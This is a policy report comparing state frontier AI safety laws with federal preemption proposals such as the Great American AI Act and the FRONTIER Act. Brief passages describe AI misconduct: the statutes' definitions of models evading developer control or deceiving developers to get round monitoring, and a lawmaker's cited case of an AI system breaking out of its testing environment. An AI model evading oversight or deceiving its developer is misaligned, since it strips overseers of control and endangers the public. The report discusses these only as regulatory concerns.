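# What Federal Preemption Would Mean for Frontier AI Safety Laws

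## The state frontier safety laws and the federal proposals to override them

Frontier AI safety laws are state statutes that require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the government. Three states have enacted such laws. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, New York the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Illinois the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026.

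Congress has passed no comparable law. Since 2025, members of Congress and the White House have proposed stopping states from enforcing such laws, sometimes offering a national rule in exchange. Lawyers call it preemption when federal law displaces state law. According to a November 29 news report, Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the main attempts of the preceding year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute. The question passes to a Democratic-controlled House of Representatives in January 2027.

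### What counts as a frontier model

In ordinary speech, a frontier model is one of the largest and most capable AI systems of its day. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines the term in a way that a company can check. It defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic on whole or decimal numbers. Requiring a foundation model excludes specialised systems, such as a program built only to forecast the weather, however much computing went into them. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting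 the work into stages. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define a frontier model in nearly identical wording.

A machine performing 10^15 operations per second would need roughly 3,200 years to complete 10^26 operations, and ten thousand such machines working together would need a little under four months.

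Legislators count the operations used to train a model because the total loosely tracks the model's capability. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, calls this training compute a useful proxy for capability and points to the link between compute and benchmark scores. Compute is also a practical measure. When revising SB 53's definitions, California's Department of Technology must consider whether a person can determine before training begins that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute count does reasonably well on both, but a capability test does badly on the first because it needs a finished model.

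SB 53 gives no reason for setting its threshold at 10^26 rather than 10^25 or 10^27. The federal AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule of January 2025, had already used 10^26 to identify the models it controlled, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" ten times lower, at 10^25. A higher threshold covers fewer companies, which the California Legislature wanted. Its findings refer to following the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

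A fixed compute threshold will cover more models as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that between 103 and 306 foundation models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028, whereas an early tally by Epoch AI found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above it. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting January 1, 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, but changing the threshold requires a new act of the legislature.

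All three states define a "frontier developer" by compute alone. They define a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Large frontier developers have heavier duties.

### What the statutes mean by catastrophic risk

The three laws leave most harms from AI alone. They concern catastrophic risk. The term covers a risk, both foreseeable and material, that the way a company builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model will play a material part in a disaster of a certain size: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or property damage above $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of the following:

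- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Each element narrows the definition. The harm must come from one incident, so thousands of separate injuries to separate users do not count as a catastrophe under the statutes. Because of the words about human oversight, the second item, on a plain reading, does not cover a cyberattack that a person directs step by step with a model's help, whatever damage it does. None of the items covers a biased hiring program. The statutes also exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and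 harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents", a narrower term for which the laws list four kinds of event. The first is accessing, altering or removing a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) without authorisation, if death or bodily injury results. The second is a loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

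Only the last can arise before any harm has occurred. If a thief copies a frontier model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt, the theft alone is not a reportable incident under this wording. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the last week of the bill's passage, lists the limitation to actual harm among the changes that the bill's supporters accepted to address opposition.

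### The duties the three laws share

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's client note, describes all three laws as built on "the same core regulatory template". The template comes from California's SB 53. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have regulated frontier models more heavily, and then convened a working group of experts. SB 53 incorporated the group's recommendations. The Assembly committee called the approach "very light-touch" and noted that it sets no particular standards for what developers disclose.

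A large frontier developer's central duty is to write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how it handles ten subjects. The framework must cover the thresholds at which the developer thinks a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations it then applies, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover cybersecurity for unreleased weights, the response to critical safety incidents, internal governance, the use of outside assessors, and the role of national and international standards. The remaining subjects are when the developer updates the framework and how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

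These requirements don't specify how safe a company's models must be. A developer could set undemanding thresholds and still satisfy the requirement to publish a framework. But the developer must also "comply with" the framework it publishes, so breaking its promises is a violation for which the state can seek a penalty. The laws make previously voluntary company policies enforceable, but leave their content mostly to the companies.

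The second duty is to publish a transparency report before or when releasing each new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must give basic facts, including the release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took under their framework. A company that already publishes a system card (the technical document that commonly accompanies a release) can put the information there. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

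A model can pose risks before release, while a company is using it only internally. The laws therefore require large developers to send the state, through a confidential channel, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

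All frontier developers, large or not, must report incidents. California requires a report to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's go to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states give the developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, though each state must eventually publish yearly summaries with names removed.

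Only the state attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties. SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, depending on severity. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The same figures appear in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as the state Senate engrossed it, and Latham & Watkins (2026), another law firm, confirms them for the enacted law. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. These penalties do not apply to smaller frontier developers, even though they are legally required to publish transparency reports and report incidents.

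The states add different requirements to this core. Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, New York and Illinois require large developers to file ownership and contact details, and California and Illinois have specific protections for employees who report dangers.

### When the laws take effect

Only California's law is in force in December 2026. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

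The history of New York's law is more complicated. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it on December 19 after negotiating changes that the legislature would make later through a chapter amendment, which the state uses to alter a bill as a condition of the governor's signature. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), lawmakers introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, the second chamber passed it on March 11, and the governor signed it on March 27. The amendment repealed the article that the original act had created and replaced it with a new one, so descriptions of the RAISE Act from 2025 are often wrong about the current law. The current law takes effect on January 1, 2027, a date that also appears in the codified text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)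 Act* (2026).

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), or on July 7, according to Latham & Watkins. This law, too, takes effect on January 1, 2027, when incident reporting and the filing requirement start. The audits and the duty to publish a framework begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

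### Preemption and its forms

Under the United States Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it displaces. Even without such a clause, courts can hold that a state law must yield because it conflicts with a federal one. States also override local rules in a similar way. SB 53 displaces local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

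One example will serve for the forms that matter here. Suppose a state requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and a federal rule would allow 15 days. A frontier model slips out of its developer's control, someone is injured, and the developer establishes the facts on March 1. The state deadline is March 4 and the federal one March 16. (To keep the example simple, nobody is in further danger, so the 24-hour rule does not apply.)

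A moratorium bans states from enforcing or passing AI laws for a fixed time without putting a federal rule in their place. The state's 72-hour duty is suspended and there is no federal 15-day rule, so the developer has no report due on March 4 or March 16. When the moratorium expires, the state can enforce its rule again.

Under ceiling preemption, Congress sets a rule and forbids states to go further. If a developer must report an out-of-control model to the federal government by March 16, a state cannot require a report by March 4, even if its legislature thinks two weeks is far too long to wait.

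Floor preemption makes the federal rule a minimum. A state's 72-hour deadline is more protective than a federal 15-day one, so it remains in force, and the developer must report to the state by March 4 and to the federal government by March 16. In practice, a company would probably prepare one report and send it to both early. If a state allowed 30 days, the federal 15-day deadline would override it.

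One-to-one preemption displaces a state duty only if the federal law imposes a duty of the same kind. The federal law in the example has a reporting rule, so it displaces the state's reporting rule and the deadline is March 16, as it would be under a ceiling. But if the state also requires a yearly audit and the federal law does not, the audit requirement stays. A broad ceiling could remove that requirement without replacing it.

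The figures in the example are close to the real ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), which compares a federal draft with the state laws, notes that the draft would give developers 15 days, as California does, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours.

Actual bills mix these forms. A ceiling may expire after a few years, like a moratorium, or cover only some subjects. Most preemption bills also include a savings clause, which lists state laws that the bill does not preempt, such as child-protection rules or general fraud law. Much of the dispute over any given bill is about which state laws fall under which clause.

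Preemption also differs from a state's own choice to accept a federal rule. All three state laws allow a developer to meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has designated, if it is substantially equivalent or stricter. The state then judges whether the federal rule is good enough. Under a preemption statute, Congress decides how much of the state's law survives, and the courts settle what Congress meant.

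### The federal proposals in order

- July 2025: the Senate votes 99–1 to strip a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum recounts.
- Late 2025: supporters of preemption in Congress try to attach it to the annual defense authorization bill, and fail.
- December 11, 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14365, which directs the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withholds some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous".
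- March 20, 2026: the White House publishes a legislative framework that asks Congress for what it calls a "minimally burdensome national standard", in the wording that Broadband Breakfast quotes.
- June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which pairs federal duties for frontier developers with three years of preemption.
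- July 2026: Obernolte and Trahan follow with the FRONTIER Act, whose preemption clause, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.
- November 19, 2026: Trahan publishes a new outline that calls for floor preemption, under which more protective state laws would stand.

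## The case for one national rule in place of state frontier laws

Supporters of a single national rule argue that frontier AI is a national product and that fifty state legislatures should not write its rules. They include White House officials, technology trade groups, free-market policy organisations and members of Congress from both parties. They broadly agree that states should stop regulating how companies develop frontier models but disagree about which federal duties, if any, should replace the state ones.

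The fullest official statement of the case for one national rule is the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published on March 20, 2026. It recommends that Congress preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard". States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children, their zoning powers over data centers, and control of their own governments' use of AI. They could not regulate AI development, which the White House calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", or penalise a developer because someone else used its model to break the law.

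Two of these recommendations could affect SB 53 and similar laws differently. An "undue burden" test might spare a law with requirements as light as SB 53's, but this is uncertain because the phrase comes from constitutional doctrine on interstate commerce and, as Just Security points out, has no established meaning in preemption law. The recommendation on AI development has no burden test. A duty to assess a model's dangers before release looks like regulation of development, so a statute based on that recommendation would probably displace it, however small the burden.

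### One model for every state

A developer trains a frontier model once, at great expense, and sells access to it across the country. Training a separate model for each state would be impractical, unlike writing a separate insurance policy for each. If California requires a developer to reduce some risk before release, customers in Texas get the altered model too, although Texans had no vote on the rule. The Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* warns that large states such as California could gain "de facto power" over the technology nationwide in this way.

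In their June 2026 Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan started from the same fact but stressed protection. They wrote that the most advanced systems are "built in one state and used in all 50", so a person's protection should not depend on their zip code.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, one strain of economic theory assigns each issue to the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its own policy. State rules work better where markets vary from place to place and local knowledge counts, while central rules work better where economies of scale are large, as in commercial aviation or drug development. Frontier training looks much more like aviation, because a model's weights are the same in Chicago and Houston and local conditions hardly change what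 it could contribute to a bioweapon. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the investment firm a16z, draws a similar line and says states should regulate harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud.

This is a good argument for having Congress write the rule for frontier models. It does not show that the rule should be light, or that states should have no rule until Congress passes one. A strict California rule may burden Texans, but a catastrophe that a California company failed to prevent may also harm them. So far, SB 53 has mostly given Texans access to public documents, since it does not set a required level of safety.

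### Catastrophic risk as a federal responsibility

Liz O'Bagy, writing for TechNet, a network of technology executives, says state officials lack the expertise and the national security context to set safety standards for frontier models. She would give the work to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, and its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. She has a point, because judging whether a model gives real help to a weapons programme may require classified knowledge of what the programme can already do, which a state emergency agency will not normally have.

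Events in 2026 strengthened this argument. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, and *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the model's cyber capabilities unprecedented. Bullock describes a marked shift among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. By June the president had signed an order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, as Obernolte and Trahan recount.

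But a minimal federal rule becomes harder to defend as the risk grows. In its March framework, the White House asks Congress to ensure that security agencies can understand frontier models and plan for the dangers, including by consulting developers. It does not propose requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents, and it opposes creating any new federal rulemaking body for AI. The framework predates the shift that Bullock describes, so it may understate what the administration would now accept. O'Bagy's objection also applies only in part to the existing state laws, because they let developers write their own safety frameworks, though state officials still need enough expertise to tell whether a company has kept its promises.

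### Diverging rules and the price of delay

Companies also want to know which rules they will face. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, said only Congress can give developers that certainty, according to NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). Matt Schruers, chief executive of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, made a similar case at a panel on December 1. He warned that states could define AI products differently and said the real question was whether the country has "a harmonized national approach or not", according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

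The conflict that Schruers cited came from online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. For frontier models, the worry is mostly about future changes, since the three existing laws share a template. Whether they already contradict one another is a separate question that depends on evidence. If the California Legislature changed SB 53's compute threshold and New York kept the old one, the same model could be a frontier model in one state but not in the other. The laws already set different deadlines, and Illinois has added an audit requirement. Utah may add a fourth law. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, told the same panel that he will bring back a bill requiring safety protocols and incident reports.

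Supporters of a single national rule often complain of a "patchwork" of state laws without separating frontier laws from other kinds. *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025), written for the trade group NetChoice, urged New York's governor in June 2025 to veto the RAISE Act, arguing partly that it would add to a harmful patchwork of state regulations. No state had a frontier safety law in force at that time, so the patchwork can only have consisted of other kinds of rules.

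Some supporters argue that Congress must act soon because preemption becomes harder as laws accumulate. "The longer you wait, the harder it gets," Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, said in May 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). Jung explains in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that lawsuits are a poor substitute for a statute because each one challenges a single law, which the challenger has to prove unconstitutional. By June, the Justice Department's task force had won once, against Colorado's AI Act, in a case that the developer xAI had brought. Jung concludes that only Congress can preempt broadly, though a patchwork of state laws still seemed inevitable to him.

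Events since then fit his prediction. Illinois enacted its law in July, and in November Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws stand. These events are relevant to when supporters should act, but they don't settle whether supporters are right.

### The $600 billion estimate

Preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035, according to CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, CFO Dive reports.

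The smaller part of the sum, $39 billion, comes from cheaper federal contracts. Wagener expects the government to spend about $1.3 trillion over the decade on professional services such as consulting and accounting. He takes a CCIA finding that AI tools make workers 15 percent more productive, assumes that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20 percent, and multiplies the two to get a 3 percent saving on the $1.3 trillion.

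The other $561 billion, about 94 percent of the total, is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Wagener starts from a projection by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year. He assumes the gain grows to that level in roughly even steps from 2026, and he counts 17.3 percent of each year's gain as federal revenue, based on the historical federal share of GDP. His table attributes the whole gain to preemption. The estimate therefore holds only if, without preemption, state laws would eliminate AI's entire projected contribution to growth for ten years.

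The study behind the projection does not support that. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, measures the 1.5 percent against a path with no AI and bases the pace of adoption on earlier technologies such as the web and cloud computing. The model does not include state law. Arnon also cites a survey in which 26 percent of workers already used generative AI at work in late 2024, when there was no preemption statute. In a "very preliminary" analysis, he estimates AI's total effect on federal deficits from 2026 to 2035 at $400 billion, less than Wagener credits to preemption through taxes alone.

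If preemption instead raised AI adoption by only a fifth, and GDP gains rose in proportion, it would account for about $94 billion in tax revenue on Wagener's other figures, rather than $561 billion. Even the fifth is a guess, taken from his procurement calculation, where he offers no evidence for it. Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had put the total at up to $269 billion. Between the two versions, the procurement savings fell from $65 billion to $39 billion and the tax revenue rose from $204 billion to $561 billion. He had changed the forecasts he used and the way he added up the gains. Neither version measures how much state laws slow adoption.

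The estimate also has very little to do with frontier laws. Wagener counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 on all subjects, using a list last updated on July 10 of that year, before any governor had signed a frontier safety law. The costs he describes fall on firms that sell or use AI tools, such as a consultancy that has to certify one model for California and another for New York. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 impose no duties on a consultancy for using a model. Their heaviest duties fall on a handful of large developers, which could probably use one well-drafted safety framework in all three states. Those duties seem unlikely to keep other businesses from using AI.

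The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's figures have the same limitation. Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber, cites a projected loss of 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output in Colorado, but those figures concern the state's algorithmic discrimination law.

Supporters have a serious reply even without the number. Frontier developers are few, but thousands of businesses build on their models. If one state delayed a model's release, or made its developer liable for what third parties do with it, every customer downstream would be affected. Wagener himself argues that a liability risk in one state can spread nationwide if developers cannot avoid that state, and few of them could avoid California. Legislatures have also tried to go further than the present laws. California's passed SB 1047, and New York's passed an earlier version of the RAISE Act, which CCIA (2025) objected would have held developers responsible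 for uses beyond their control. California's governor vetoed the first, and New York's governor negotiated changes to the second. Companies planning years ahead may not want to rely on future governors to do the same.

This reply works best against laws that states have not yet passed. It gives Congress a reason to stop a state from blocking a model's release or punishing a developer for a third party's crime. It gives much less reason to preempt a requirement to publish a safety plan, which barely burdens downstream users.

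### How much federal regulation supporters would accept

The main objection to the 2025 moratorium was that "you can't preempt something with nothing", as Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a center-right think tank, put it in Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026). Some supporters of preemption would still come close to doing that. A January coalition letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), asks Congress to preempt certain state AI laws temporarily while it develops a lasting framework, so state duties could end before any federal duties took effect. CCIA, NetChoice, TechFreedom and R Street signed the R Street Institute's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025), which favors enforcing existing laws against misuse over broad regulation of foundation models.

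Congress has used preemption to deregulate before. The Institute for Law & AI notes that in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, Congress barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services and sharply reduced federal regulation of the same things, relying on competition instead. Passengers can compare fares and choose another airline, but the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have been the developer's customers. Congress also kept federal regulation of aircraft safety, which is the closer parallel to catastrophic AI risk.

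Obernolte and Houchin, an Indiana Republican, want to pair preemption with binding national duties, a combination that needs its own defence. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Houchin warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would leave the country behind China. But the bill that she and Obernolte introduced in July would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Houchin defended it by pointing to an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, and said such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

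The trade groups' positions are less clear. O'Bagy says that hers is "not an argument for no regulation", and TechNet welcomed the FRONTIER Act as part of a continuing conversation without endorsing it. NetChoice's Hedger complained that the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the FRONTIER Act. Schruers told the December panel that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure, and he suggested drawing on international standards bodies. That request is reasonable, but it does not commit CCIA to accepting an audit once lawmakers have defined one. Trahan's November proposal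 also would not give Schruers the uniformity he wants, because Illinois could keep any audit rule more protective than the federal one.

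## The case for trading state laws for a federal frontier standard

Some people who want more regulation of frontier AI would give up the state laws to get a federal one. Under this trade, states would stop enforcing their own rules on catastrophic risk, and Congress would require developers to publish safety frameworks, accept outside audits and report serious incidents. Companies would get the single rulebook that CCIA and TechNet want. The public would get a better-funded regulator with more technical staff than a state agency can afford. The value of the trade depends mostly on how much state law the preemption clause removes and on whether the federal duties last as long as the preemption.

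### How Obernolte and Trahan reached a deal

By December 2025, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was saying that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress set a "reasonable standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan turned the idea into a detailed draft. Obernolte had backed the 2025 moratorium and then, as Bullock recounts, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Trahan eventually joined him, and wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her.

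They released their draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4, 2026. The president had signed his order on voluntary model reviews on June 1, and OpenAI had published its blueprint for a federal framework on June 2, as Khan notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

As a concession, Obernolte accepted binding federal duties. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and hire federally licensed auditors to check them twice a year, and violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day. The draft also authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, which Trahan said was getting $15 million.

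Trahan conceded a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, she said she would accept preemption only in exchange for the strongest possible federal standard, because preemption without a meaningful standard is just a moratorium. States also had to keep their power over AI products in use, such as a system that screens job applicants. Finally, the preemption had to expire so that Congress would have to review whether the law was working. If the bill passed in 2026, it would expire in December 2029. She contrasted this with Section 230, a 1996 law with no expiry date that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

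Mythos mattered to Trahan because of its cyber capabilities. She told Hendrix that the model had shown "in an instant" how much risk comes with AI, while Congress was still working at its usual pace. Mythos also fit her proposed division between federal and state power. A model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software is dangerous in any product, so she would regulate model development nationally and leave the products to the states.

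This is a good reason for Congress to act quickly but a weaker one for preemption, because Congress could impose the same duties on the developer of the next Mythos and leave SB 53 in force. The more practical reason for preemption was that a bill needed votes from Republicans, who controlled Congress and the White House. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsored the July bill, called it imperfect but said the country needs "a bill like this that can actually pass this Congress", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

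### Bullock's argument for a narrow trade

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, made the most detailed case for the trade while opposing the June draft. He begins with the possibility that AI will have extremely serious national security consequences within ten years, and perhaps within two. If that happens, the government may have to intervene heavily in how companies develop AI. He thinks the federal government would have to do this, because it has far more expertise and money than any state and the Constitution makes national security its job.

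A government can't build that expertise in a few months, so Bullock wants Congress to start before an emergency. He credits this point to Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment. On this view, even a modest federal law would be worth having, because the office enforcing it would hire technical staff and learn how the companies work.

Bullock also thinks federal duties would achieve more than almost identically worded state duties, because a federal agency could write detailed rules under them. His example is xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing what he calls a "barebones" framework. California has no realistic way to demand a better one, whereas the June draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for frameworks.

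He would therefore accept one-to-one preemption of the states' transparency, audit and reporting duties, which he calls "a very reasonable compromise". He also predicts that if the sponsors clearly showed that their bill did no more than this, an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community, and other opponents such as child safety advocates, would probably support it or stay neutral.

But Trahan's own office said the June draft would also displace California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data, and part of a California law on labelling AI-generated content, Roll Call reports. Bullock expected courts to go further and displace parts of the Texas and Colorado AI laws, and possibly some child safety rules for chatbots, which the draft had no provisions to replace. The draft would also have blocked new state laws on AI development for three years.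 Bullock considered this the greater loss because the risks and the public demand for stronger laws were likely to grow in that time. He concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written, and urged the sponsors to narrow the preemption and strengthen the federal duties.

Bullock's objection to the June draft is convincing, and part of it doesn't depend on how courts would read the text, because Trahan's office had already conceded AB 2013. But his case for the trade has a gap. The need for federal expertise is a reason to create a federal office, which Congress could do without preempting state laws.

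Bullock's best answer is that waiting for a better deal also has drawbacks. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. In practice, this meant withdrawing the model from the public. Whether or not the danger justified the order, Bullock objects that officials improvised it under laws written for other purposes and gave the company no due process. Without a federal statute, he expects them to keep handling dangerous models this way, and state laws can't prevent that.

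### How safety groups responded to the June draft

AI safety groups liked much of the federal half of the June draft but objected to the preemption. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. MacKenzie reports in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* that ARI's president, former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, said the draft would turn a floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and told the Washington Examiner that relying on licensed auditors was less risky than going without them. He still wanted states to keep the lead on AI protections.

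Opposition also came from outside the safety groups. Hendrix lists the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge and the union federation AFL-CIO among the critics of the preemption clause. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that more than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress on June 16 to remove the preemption. The draft's supporters included two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council.

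### What changed in the July bill

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the frontier sections of the draft and introduced them as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. These are the main differences between the June draft, as Roll Call and Bullock describe it, and the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026):

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Laws that put new duties on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting |
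| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside review | Licensed auditors for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | A yearly compliance audit for large developers, plus licensed auditors for the very largest |
| Federal office | CAISI, with $100 million a year authorized for three years | A new Under Secretary of Commerce, with no dedicated budget |
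| Whistleblowers | Protection for reporting violations of federal law | No protection |

The July bill sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. The very largest have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. The $50 million threshold is low enough to include companies that spend heavily on AI but have few sales so far.

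The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Federal officials could restrict a model on that ground only by following the bill's procedure, which gives the developer a hearing and lets it go to court after a final order. This would give developers some protection against another improvised order like the one in June.

The change that mattered most to the safety groups was the narrower preemption clause, which comes much closer to a one-to-one trade of state laws for a federal standard. The clause also expressly exempts state laws that protect minors. One of the main political objections to the draft had been that it might override those laws.

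### Who came round and who did not

Bullock, who had judged the June draft harmful overall, called the July bill the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, though he still wanted some flaws fixed. His comment appears in *What They're Saying*, a July 28 press release from Lori Trahan's office that quotes people from nine organisations. Public Knowledge also became more supportive, calling the bill "the best proposal (so far)", according to *ICYMI*, from the same office.

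The nine are the Institute for Law & AI, Fathom, the Alliance for a Better Future, Secure AI Now, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), Encode AI, the Carnegie Endowment, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Canary Institute for AI Policy. Not all of them are safety groups, and their praise varied considerably. Leicht, at Carnegie, called the bill "actually worth going for". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said it got the regulatory balance right. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called it only "meaningfully better" than the draft and said important issues remained. AVERI called it the strongest federal proposal to date, but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

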